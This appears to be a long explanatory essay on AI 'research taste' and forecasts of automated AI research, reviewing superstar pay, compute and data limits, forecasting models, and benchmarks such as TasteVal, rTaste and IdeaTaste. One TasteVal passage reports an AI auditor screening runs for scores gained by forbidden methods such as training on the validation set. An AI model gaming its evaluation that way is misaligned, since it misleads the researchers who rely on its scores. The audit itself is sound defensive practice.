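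The essay argues that pay isn't proportional to ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people can't name the runner-up. The effect occurs when one person's work reaches a very large market and quantity can't easily replace quality. AI research seems to meet both conditions. A single improvement can reach nearly a billion users of the same few models, and two good researchers can't replace an excellent one if the laboratory can run only so many experiments.

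For example, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing should be willing to pay one researcher up to $100 million a year more than the next-best candidate if that researcher's ideas would save an extra 1 percent of that spending.

High pay has other possible causes too. Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Many of them manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay heavily for a small edge, and Epoch AI adds that they may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Research also takes several skills, and if their effects multiply, modest advantages compound quickly. Someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills would be 7.6 times as productive, without having extraordinary taste.

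So pay is weak evidence of how much better the best researchers are. It is better evidence that several lesser researchers can't replace one of the best, since otherwise companies would hire the cheaper group. Even this is doubtful if companies are paying for what a researcher knows of a rival's secrets. Following researchers' pay for some years after they change jobs could test this, since a premium for good taste should last after the secrets are out of date.

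### If computing power is the limit

Informal polls suggest that computing power matters less than the researchers who named experiments as the main constraint might think. Those researchers might say that judgment matters only as far as it saves computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a Twitter poll with 185 answers in which the median respondent expected ten times the compute to speed up their research between 1.2 and 2 times. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median was 1.18 times. These six also expected to keep 60 percent of their speed with a tenth of the compute, compared with the 10 percent they would keep if compute were the only limit.

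Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a lower figure, 40 percent, for people who build the largest models, because they may need more chips than safety researchers do. The polls also asked people about their own research, but extra chips might help a company more if it had time to reorganize around them.

The best reply to the compute objection is that a company with good judgment gets more from each experiment, as in the AI Futures Model. Amdahl's law limits only how quickly people finish their tasks, so good judgment can still make those tasks more valuable.

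Estimates differ on how much better judgment in choosing experiments could help. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three, which is 50% more insights with no extra chips. If all insights were equally valuable, perfect judgment would produce ten, five times as many as the very good researcher gets. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at selecting experiments.

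The two views can both be right only if some experiments are worth vastly more than others, or if a better mind learns much more from the same result. Suppose there are 100 possible experiments, of which one is worth 100 points, nine are worth 10 each and ninety are worth 1 each. Ten chosen at random would bring 28 points on average, while the best ten would bring 190. Perfect judgment would therefore do nearly seven times as well as random choice, which is still far short of 1,000 times. To reach 1,000, AI would have to come up with experiments that nobody has thought of.

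### If engineering is enough

In Import AI, Clark argues that AI may not need brilliant ideas to automate its own development. The field has had a few big ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but people mostly scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Clark thinks AI could keep doing this even if it were fairly uncreative, though more slowly than if it had new ideas of its own. In May 2026 he estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI research without any human involvement would happen by the end of 2028.

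Part of the evidence is a test in which Anthropic's models try to speed up a small training program. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. On a broader test of adapting small language models, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 percent that April, while versions made by the original developers' staff scored 51 percent. Both tests have a fixed goal and a score, so they provide little evidence about AI's ability to choose a research direction. Clark concludes that AI can automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that how much of the research AI can do remains unclear.

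Engineering can also save computing power, which makes it a partial substitute for judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider an AI that codes better and much faster than any person. Companies now divide their chips among several teams, partly because the chips would sit idle if one team had them all and was busy writing code. With almost instant coding, the most important team could use all the chips for a while. AI agents could also check every experiment for bugs before it started and stop failing runs at any hour. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that these changes, together with smaller and more elaborate experiments, would make AI software progress about five times as fast, even with people still choosing the experiments.

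Reported gains so far are smaller. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked specifically about value because people tend to think of speed instead, and estimates of speed gains are probably higher. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one. When AI makes work faster, researchers need some taste to decide which work is worth doing.

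METR's simpler model has no separate term for taste and provides the clearest case for expecting great progress from automation and more chips alone. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research and development by around late 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

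The 99 percent covers all of AI research and development, including planning, and METR treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. The model therefore doesn't imply that research could do without taste. It does leave out superhuman taste, which METR says could make later progress faster than predicted.

The model also depends heavily on new chips, because its returns to labor diminish steeply. With a labor exponent of 0.2, about the middle of its range, the hundredfold gain in human attention per task at 99 percent automation raises research output only 2.5 times. Growth in computing power, which the model puts at 2.6 times a year until 2029, contributes more. A company that couldn't buy chips nearly that fast would have more reason to care about research taste.

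### Many small improvements

Progress may also come from many modest optimizations, without any single great discovery. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that changes to model architecture, data selection, optimizers (the methods that adjust a model during training) and numerical precision could each bring a twofold speed-up. If those gains multiplied, the total speed-up would be sixteenfold.

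Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model (2026) shows how such gains might run out. As Epoch AI explains it, researchers search for ideas independently, and each unit of effort finds new ones in proportion to how many findable ideas remain, so the value of adding another researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. If there are 100 ideas and each researcher in turn finds a tenth of those left, the first researcher finds ten, the tenth finds about four and the fiftieth finds almost nothing.

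A company with thousands of AI engineers could therefore make the easy improvements very quickly and then slow down. Taste would matter little at first, when nearly every idea would work, and more once the remaining improvements were hard to find.

The best reply is that researchers can divide up the work instead of searching independently, and that they differ in what they notice. Copies of one AI system could coordinate well but might all overlook the same things. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of diversity could cut research speed by 5 to about 70 percent.

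### If data is the limit

Another of Forethought's five researchers pointed to data from the physical world. Robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need real measurements, which come slowly however fast an AI can think. This researcher suggested using the extra thinking to build laboratories that give faster feedback. Language models can improve for some time with experiments that run entirely inside a data center, so this limit may not matter much until companies want AI to do more physical work.

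Data could hold up ordinary AI research sooner than that. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. In December 2025 Lifland set his own median forecast at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, partly because data might fall behind but mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves, will probably ease the data shortage. One of Forethought's interviewees imagined a large organization of AI systems working on hard problems together and the next model being trained on their output. This approach seems most promising where a computer can check the answers, as with code and proofs. Someone would still have to measure physical facts, such as how a robot's hand slips on wet glass, and good judgment would help mainly in deciding what to measure.

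### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

METR (2025) reported forecasts from eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate much, so most of any speed-up would have to come from better software.

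Some people have since come to expect faster progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, if not more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had improved at mathematics, which also weakens one of Clark's premises from May, that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. But a computer can check a proof, while a new training method has to be tried out on chips. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can have good ideas than that it can choose well among experiments that need a lot of computing power.

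The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil put the median date at 2040 and gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even if Patel is right about AI researchers in the next two years, an explosion might not follow, because those researchers might have to wait for chips. The forecasts of 2030 and 2040 are much harder to reconcile.

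Erdil had earlier made a similar argument with Matthew Barnett. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize it, AI research depends on experiments and data as well as thinking, so a feedback loop in software alone would soon weaken, after improving AI's efficiency less than tenfold. Erdil and Barnett also argued that AI research takes such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate much of the ordinary economy first. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first, and plenty of data to do it with. The spread of coding agents supports their view that AI research will be automated early. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because an AI that has automated coding still has to wait for its experiments.

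## Tests of designing and interpreting experiments

Until October 2026, forecasters estimated AI research taste mostly by asking people. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published that month, measures the experimental half of it directly. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) had already described taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. Most earlier tests of research judgment were retrospective, for instance asking models to rank finished papers. Others scored whole research projects, so a model could make up for poor judgment with good coding. In TasteVal, test-takers have to choose experiments before anyone knows the results, and they all get the same coder.

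### Separating judgment from coding

Each attempt has two roles. The Researcher, a person or an AI model, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model, and the Researcher never sees the code.

The Researcher sends the Coder a description of one experiment in ordinary language. A monitor rejects the description if it is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, or so detailed that it dictates the code. When the experiment finishes, a second monitor checks the Coder's report for interpretations and suggestions, since the Researcher could then benefit from the Coder's judgment. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.

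Every run gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a type of Nvidia GPU, and has to finish within 120 hours of real time. Only hours when the GPU is busy count toward the 40, so the Researcher can think while the GPU is idle without using up its computing time. After each submission, the Researcher sees its score on a validation set, which is data for checking progress. The final result depends on a separate test set that the Researcher never sees, so happening to suit the validation data doesn't improve a solution's final result.

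The eight tasks use text and images. They include choosing training text, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves, spending about 30 hours on each, and made sure the best achievable score was far beyond what an expert could reach. They keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data, but this also prevents outside researchers from rerunning the test or judging whether the tasks are fair.

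For comparison, they hired 24 people with research experience related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. The experts worked with the same Coder and budgets, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. To match this baseline, a model's typical performance has to equal the best of about three specialists. That is a demanding standard, but three people are too few to show what the best researchers in a field could do.

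The experts also had to get used to an unusual way of working. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their descriptions per run, versus 0.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, usually because the description left something out. Rejections used no GPU time and fell 69 percent between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten, so they probably didn't hinder the experts much.

Two of the researchers Owen interviewed suggested that people notice more when they write their own code. If the same is true of models, the split could also handicap them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The difference is well within the noise, so giving up the coding did not measurably harm this one model's judgment. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work only half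 as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random gains in the validation score.

### How the multiplier works

In the paper's worked example, a score of 0 stands for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's result at the end of the 40 hours. The model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is therefore 40/20 = 2. Its performance multiplier, which compares only the final scores, is 1.5.

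When the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a compute multiplier of 0.07 because the experts matched its final score in about 7 percent of its 40 hours, or a little under three hours.

A model much weaker than the experts may never reach even their first score, so comparing it with them can't distinguish it from other weak models. A model much stronger than the experts gets credit for passing them quickly but not for any progress after that. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0 as a reference for each model, whichever is closest to it in time, and convert the result into expert units. If a new model needed half the compute of Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 had 1.3 times the experts' taste, the new model would have 2.6 times the experts' taste. The conversion is rough because the ratio between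 two references varies as much as ninefold from task to task.

### Models overtake the expert baseline

Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on each task. The table gives some of the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
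| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

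Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. It and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but using only the other seven to score all the models barely changes either result. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model can do far better than the experts on one and far worse on another. The errors mostly shift all the models' scores in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

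From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, a rate of about 1.8-fold a year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate of about 16-fold a year. The change comes at GPT-5.2's release on December 11, 2025, although resampling the data puts it there in only 48 percent of samples, and at a nearby release in most of the others. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with changes that included using different references and dropping the two newest models, and the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

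Cheating doesn't seem to explain the rise. An AI auditor looked for runs whose scores came from forbidden methods, most often training on the validation set, and the authors checked the flagged runs and excluded the confirmed cases. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0.

The models were also much cheaper. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mainly because of the expert's pay. At the paper's price of $2.50 per GPU hour, the 40 GPU hours cost only $100 of the $282. Most of the rest went to the AI agents' thinking and coding, which the compute multiplier leaves out. This omission would matter less at a company whose experiments each use thousands of GPUs.

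METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a rough comparison with research that people and AI do together. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 has about 4.3 times the multiplier of Opus 4.6. The pilot's gap may be smaller because people supplied some of the judgment in both groups. But the pilot also measured human hours, included the coding and used a slightly different model, so the two figures can't be compared closely.

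### Why final scores show no sudden change

The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. The same runs show one skill speeding up sharply and another growing steadily, which is possible if progress within a run slows over time.

For example, GPT-5.2's final results were about 70 percent as good as the experts', and its compute multiplier of 0.28 means that the experts needed roughly 11 of their 40 hours to get that far. The last 30 percent took them the other 29 hours. A slight improvement in final results can therefore save many hours for a model near the experts' level but few for a much weaker one.

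The table fits this explanation. Each doubling of the final score went with about two doublings of the compute multiplier between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and with more than four between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. If progress within a run slows down, a shorter budget should also bring the two trends closer together. This happened when Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off early. The compute multiplier's recent doubling time got longer, and the final score's got shorter, falling to 10.5 months at a budget of five hours.

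The scoring rule may also add to the steepness. The paper counts the weaker run as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving long before. Suppose a model and an expert both make their last improvement after 25 hours and finish with almost the same score. If the model is slightly behind, its multiplier is 25/40, or 0.63. If it is slightly ahead, its multiplier is 40/25, or 1.6. A tiny improvement in its score can therefore multiply its measured taste by 2.6. Long plateaus do happen. Even Fable 5.1 improved its solution after hour 30 in only 43 percent of runs. Averaging over many runs smooths out the jump, but models went from below the experts to above them during 2026, when the trend was steepest.

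So part of the break may come from how the multiplier works rather than from a sudden change in the models. The saving in GPU hours is still real, and it is what matters to a company short of experiment compute. But a multiplier that doubles every three months doesn't mean the results get twice as good in that time.

### What the experts did better

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so it was less likely to notice when a gain was due to luck.

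The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. It seldom gave up on an idea partway through and usually canceled experiments only because of technical faults. The experts canceled about 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts also followed the Coder's work more closely. Researchers could ask an AI called the Liaison about the Coder's progress, and the median expert asked 28 questions. In nearly a third of the model runs, the model asked none.

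Models that do all this worse and still reach the experts' scores sooner must have some other advantage. The results don't show what it is, although knowing the published literature well is an obvious possibility. The weakness may also matter less in this test, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick scoring and little noise. Mistaking luck for progress does less harm there than in research where each run takes weeks and is too expensive to repeat.

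More thinking can produce some of the missing habits. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. In a further test, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, listed conditions for stopping a run and searched the literature more widely. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort and cost 53 percent more. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. If it is real, a company short of GPU time for experiments could partly compensate by paying for more thinking, without training a better model.

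### Taste and metric optimization

TasteVal gives the Researcher a clear target and a reliable score after every submission. A skeptic could say it measures how well a model raises its score, which is less than most people mean by research taste.

One of the side studies supports this view. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 official submissions from 18 models by how original their methods were. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part. To count as "invented", a submission had to include a part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 did, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

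The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. The result is therefore less damaging to the models than it sounds, because 40 hours on one GPU may not call for invention, or the standard for counting a submission as invented may be too high. Most submissions from runs with multipliers below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs above that level were composed. Older models such as o1 often found one valid solution and then only adjusted its settings. Recent models do seem to have learned more than how to tune faster, though their progress came without any new kind of idea. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the trend may slow if further gains require one.

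In another experiment, covering four tasks, the Researcher had no access to the validation data or the scoring rule and was told only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it expected to resemble the hidden data, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data were often poor predictors of the real score.

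A loss of about half suggests that much of the measured skill depends on having a good score to follow, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version, so the 0.54 comes from comparing a model without the score to experts who had it. The models might do better against experts who also lacked it. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly when the target is unclear, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

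In real research, nobody supplies a measure of progress, and choosing a good one is a large part of judgment. The version without a score comes closer to this than the main test, but it still assumes that a correct score exists and that the Researcher should try to raise it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments. A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. They took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and gave each model a description of the experiment and the scores of previous experiments in the same run. They measured errors relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because training is partly random.

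The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it around October 2030. Prediction has improved gradually since GPT-4 Turbo, at about 0.05 a year, so better prediction of individual scores is unlikely to explain much of the sudden rise in the compute multiplier. An AI can also choose good experiments without predicting their scores exactly, if it can tell which ones are worth trying.

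TasteVal seems to measure a real but narrow kind of judgment, the ability to use a limited number of experiments well when the goal is already clear. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' times with about half as many experiments, so it didn't win by trying more things. Much of the work at AI companies has clear goals, such as lowering a model's prediction error or making it run faster. The test is much weaker evidence about research where the hard part is deciding what to measure.

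### Putting the measurement into the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn then used their measured rate in two models of AI progress. Both models relate improvements in AI research to general capability, not to calendar time, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared compute multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points (interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before that.

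The AI Futures Model simulations started from the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, was using in August 2026, in which taste doubles about every 8 points. Changing this to every 4.6 points had the following effects across 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
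| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The authors call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project also supported the design of the test. Involving them was a sensible way to get a measurement that fits their model, but it makes the result less independent of that model than it might look.

The 88 percent holds only if taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as each simulation lasts and Kokotajlo's other parameters are about right. The 4.6-point rate comes from less than a year of data. The same calculation with data up to December 2025 would have given a slower rate than Kokotajlo's and made a taste-only singularity less likely. Even the recent data don't rule out his figure of 8 points, which lies inside the interval.

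Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate applies to research at the largest companies, which run huge experiments in parallel, only if the rate of improvement is the same there. Their tasks use one GPU, have quick and reliable scores, and never require working with other researchers. They think taste in using parallel experiments may well be improving faster than what they measured, which would make their estimate too slow. Real research is also messier than their tasks, which could make the estimate too fast.

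The unit of the multiplier also matters. Reaching a result in half the time on the same GPU doubles the speed of research, as doubling taste does in the AI Futures Model. But if a twofold multiplier is only equivalent to having twice as many chips, it speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.6, because the model assumes diminishing returns to experiment compute. With unlimited coding, taste in the model's sense would then double about every 7 points, which is close to what Kokotajlo originally assumed.

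The most doubtful assumption is that strategic taste, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as experimental taste. Suppose the two matter equally, so that doubling one of them makes overall taste about 1.4 times as good. If strategic taste didn't improve while experimental taste doubled every 4.6 points, overall taste would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's original assumption, so the new measurement would make a taste-only singularity less likely instead of more. There is some reason to expect strategic taste to lag. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

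Jaffe and Sherburn also add taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent for progress to sustain itself, compared with an estimated gain of about 9 percent. Better experimental taste adds to this gain because the same experiments produce more progress. The productivity of experiment compute doubles every 4.6 points, which is about 15 percent per point. This applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments, so if that share were half, the contribution would be about half as large.

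With both benefits included, progress sustains itself if the return to researcher quality (how much an increase in that quality adds to progress) is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold. This comparison assumes that their figure doesn't already include experimental taste. If it does, the same gain is counted twice.

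It also assumes a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to human researchers. If a third of the spending still went to them, only values in the upper half of the range would be high enough, and no value in the range would be once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. Companies that employ many human researchers and spend heavily on experiments are therefore still some way from the point where better experimental taste would make progress self-sustaining.

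## Tests of choosing research questions and ideas

TasteVal could score experimental taste because every task came with a target. Strategic taste has no such target, so researchers must decide what counts as a good choice before they can test it. Some run the chosen experiments and look at the results. Others judge a model's ideas against later publications, citation counts, or the work of one admired scholar. Models do much better by some of these standards than by others.

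### Running every experiment, even the ones ranked last

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments per paper. The papers came out in August and September 2026, so the models had little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked once alone and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticized the drafts and a fourth chose the final five. For every experiment, the model named one number to measure and a threshold it should pass. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

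Another AI system, the executor, attempted all 415 experiments, whereas in ordinary research nobody learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out. Each attempt ran on a machine with one GPU for at most 45 minutes. Of the 415 experiments, 194 counted as sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if the executor had followed the plan and produced valid evidence, and new if two AI judges had searched the literature and found nothing close.

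About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models were good, which is a good yield when a set of five cost about $15 for a single AI researcher and $24 for a team. But few of the ideas were surprising. Three AI reviewers judged that 66 percent of the experiments built on the original paper, 24 percent checked one of its claims and only 5 percent opened a new direction. Of the 194 good experiments, 73 went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. For one paper on faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams. A company that ran a thousand copies of these models might therefore pay for the same few ideas many times.

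The rankings are closer to what a laboratory short of experiment compute needs. The experiment a model ranked first was also the auditors' favorite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. However, the experiment the model had written down first did almost as well. The top-ranked experiment led by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47 percent of cases, which left only about half the sample to show a difference, so Kanke could easily have missed a real advantage. Writing order may also reflect some judgment, if models tend to start with their best idea, but they seem mostly to have started with the most obvious one. Of the experiments written first, 61 percent appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the six models had made from the paper alone, compared with 35 percent of those written fifth.

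### What the designers knew about their own experiments

Kanke graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where passing the threshold counts as 1 and missing it as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it doesn't. The models averaged 0.192. Using the pass rate of experiments on the other papers as the forecast would have scored 0.240.

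The models' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but not much more so than those of a reader of their plans. A fresh copy of the same model, the same-model judge, received the paper and the five written plans without the code, the literature search or the first copy's reasoning. It forecast about as well as the designer (a difference of 0.006, well within the noise), and its first choice was the auditors' favorite about as often. A person who has spent a week on a problem usually expects to know things about an experiment that the plan leaves out. The designer apparently gained little such knowledge from its reading, although the set-up may have reduced this advantage by requiring every plan to be complete enough for a stranger to carry out.

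Whether an experiment passes depends partly on how strict a threshold the model set, so passing is not a sign of good taste. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a confidence bound to clear the threshold, which is stricter than requiring only the measured value to clear it. Their sound experiments passed 25 percent of the time, versus 52 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Yet the two OpenAI models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. Training models to propose experiments that pass would mostly lead them to set easier thresholds.

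Kanke did not compare models with human researchers, but *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, did. Models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment to about 80 percent on those they thought feasible to predict. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent even when they reported high confidence. Knowing which predictions to trust can let researchers skip some experiments even when overall accuracy is low.

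The other weakness of rTaste is that AI systems supplied every label. Two of the three auditors were models that Kanke was also testing, and all three judged an experiment's value after seeing its result. They ranked experiments higher if they had passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer, and they also favored obvious follow-ups. If AI models share a bias toward safe experiments, such auditors would reward it and miss the better choice. There is some evidence that the auditors could find defects, which is the simpler part of the job. When another model planted one defect in each of ten finished experiments, a majority of the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms about the originals. Pairs of auditors agreed moderately about research value but poorly about whether the executor had followed the plan. The count of 194 is therefore rough, and a panel of human researchers might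 have chosen quite different experiments.

### Ideas that people carried out

Human reviewers also have trouble judging untested ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang, who ran that study, then tested whether the ratings held once the ideas were carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

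| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores. The human ideas were significantly better on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate data point, but none of the differences is significant if the scores are compared by idea, of which there were 43. Comparing by idea is safer because several reviews of one project aren't independent. So the AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but there is only weak evidence that they ended up worse than the human ones.

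The researchers also spent about 20 percent more hours on the human ideas, which could explain some of the gap, although reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is poor evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026, but it is better evidence about judging ideas. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting after execution. Any test that scores only proposals has this problem, whether the judges are people or models.

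### What researchers published next

Carrying out ideas is slow, so Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used the choices of whole research communities as the standard. AI agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields (machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research) and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these proposals with the papers people published between January and August 2026.

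The study compared the proposals and papers by their references and their ideas. It measured the overlap in references as the number that a proposal and a paper shared, divided by the number of distinct references in the two combined. If each cites 20 works and they share ten, the overlap is 10 out of 30, or 33 percent. Each proposal was scored against the closest paper, and each paper against the closest proposal. To compare ideas, one language model broke every abstract into the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan, and another decided which parts matched. Parts that rarely match counted for more.

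Human papers don't match each other very well either. By the same measures, the 2026 papers scored 16 to 21 percent against one another on references and 11 to 14 percent on ideas. The AI proposals reached about 26 percent of that human level on references and 18 percent on ideas, so they covered only about 2 percent of the human papers' content, weighted by rarity.

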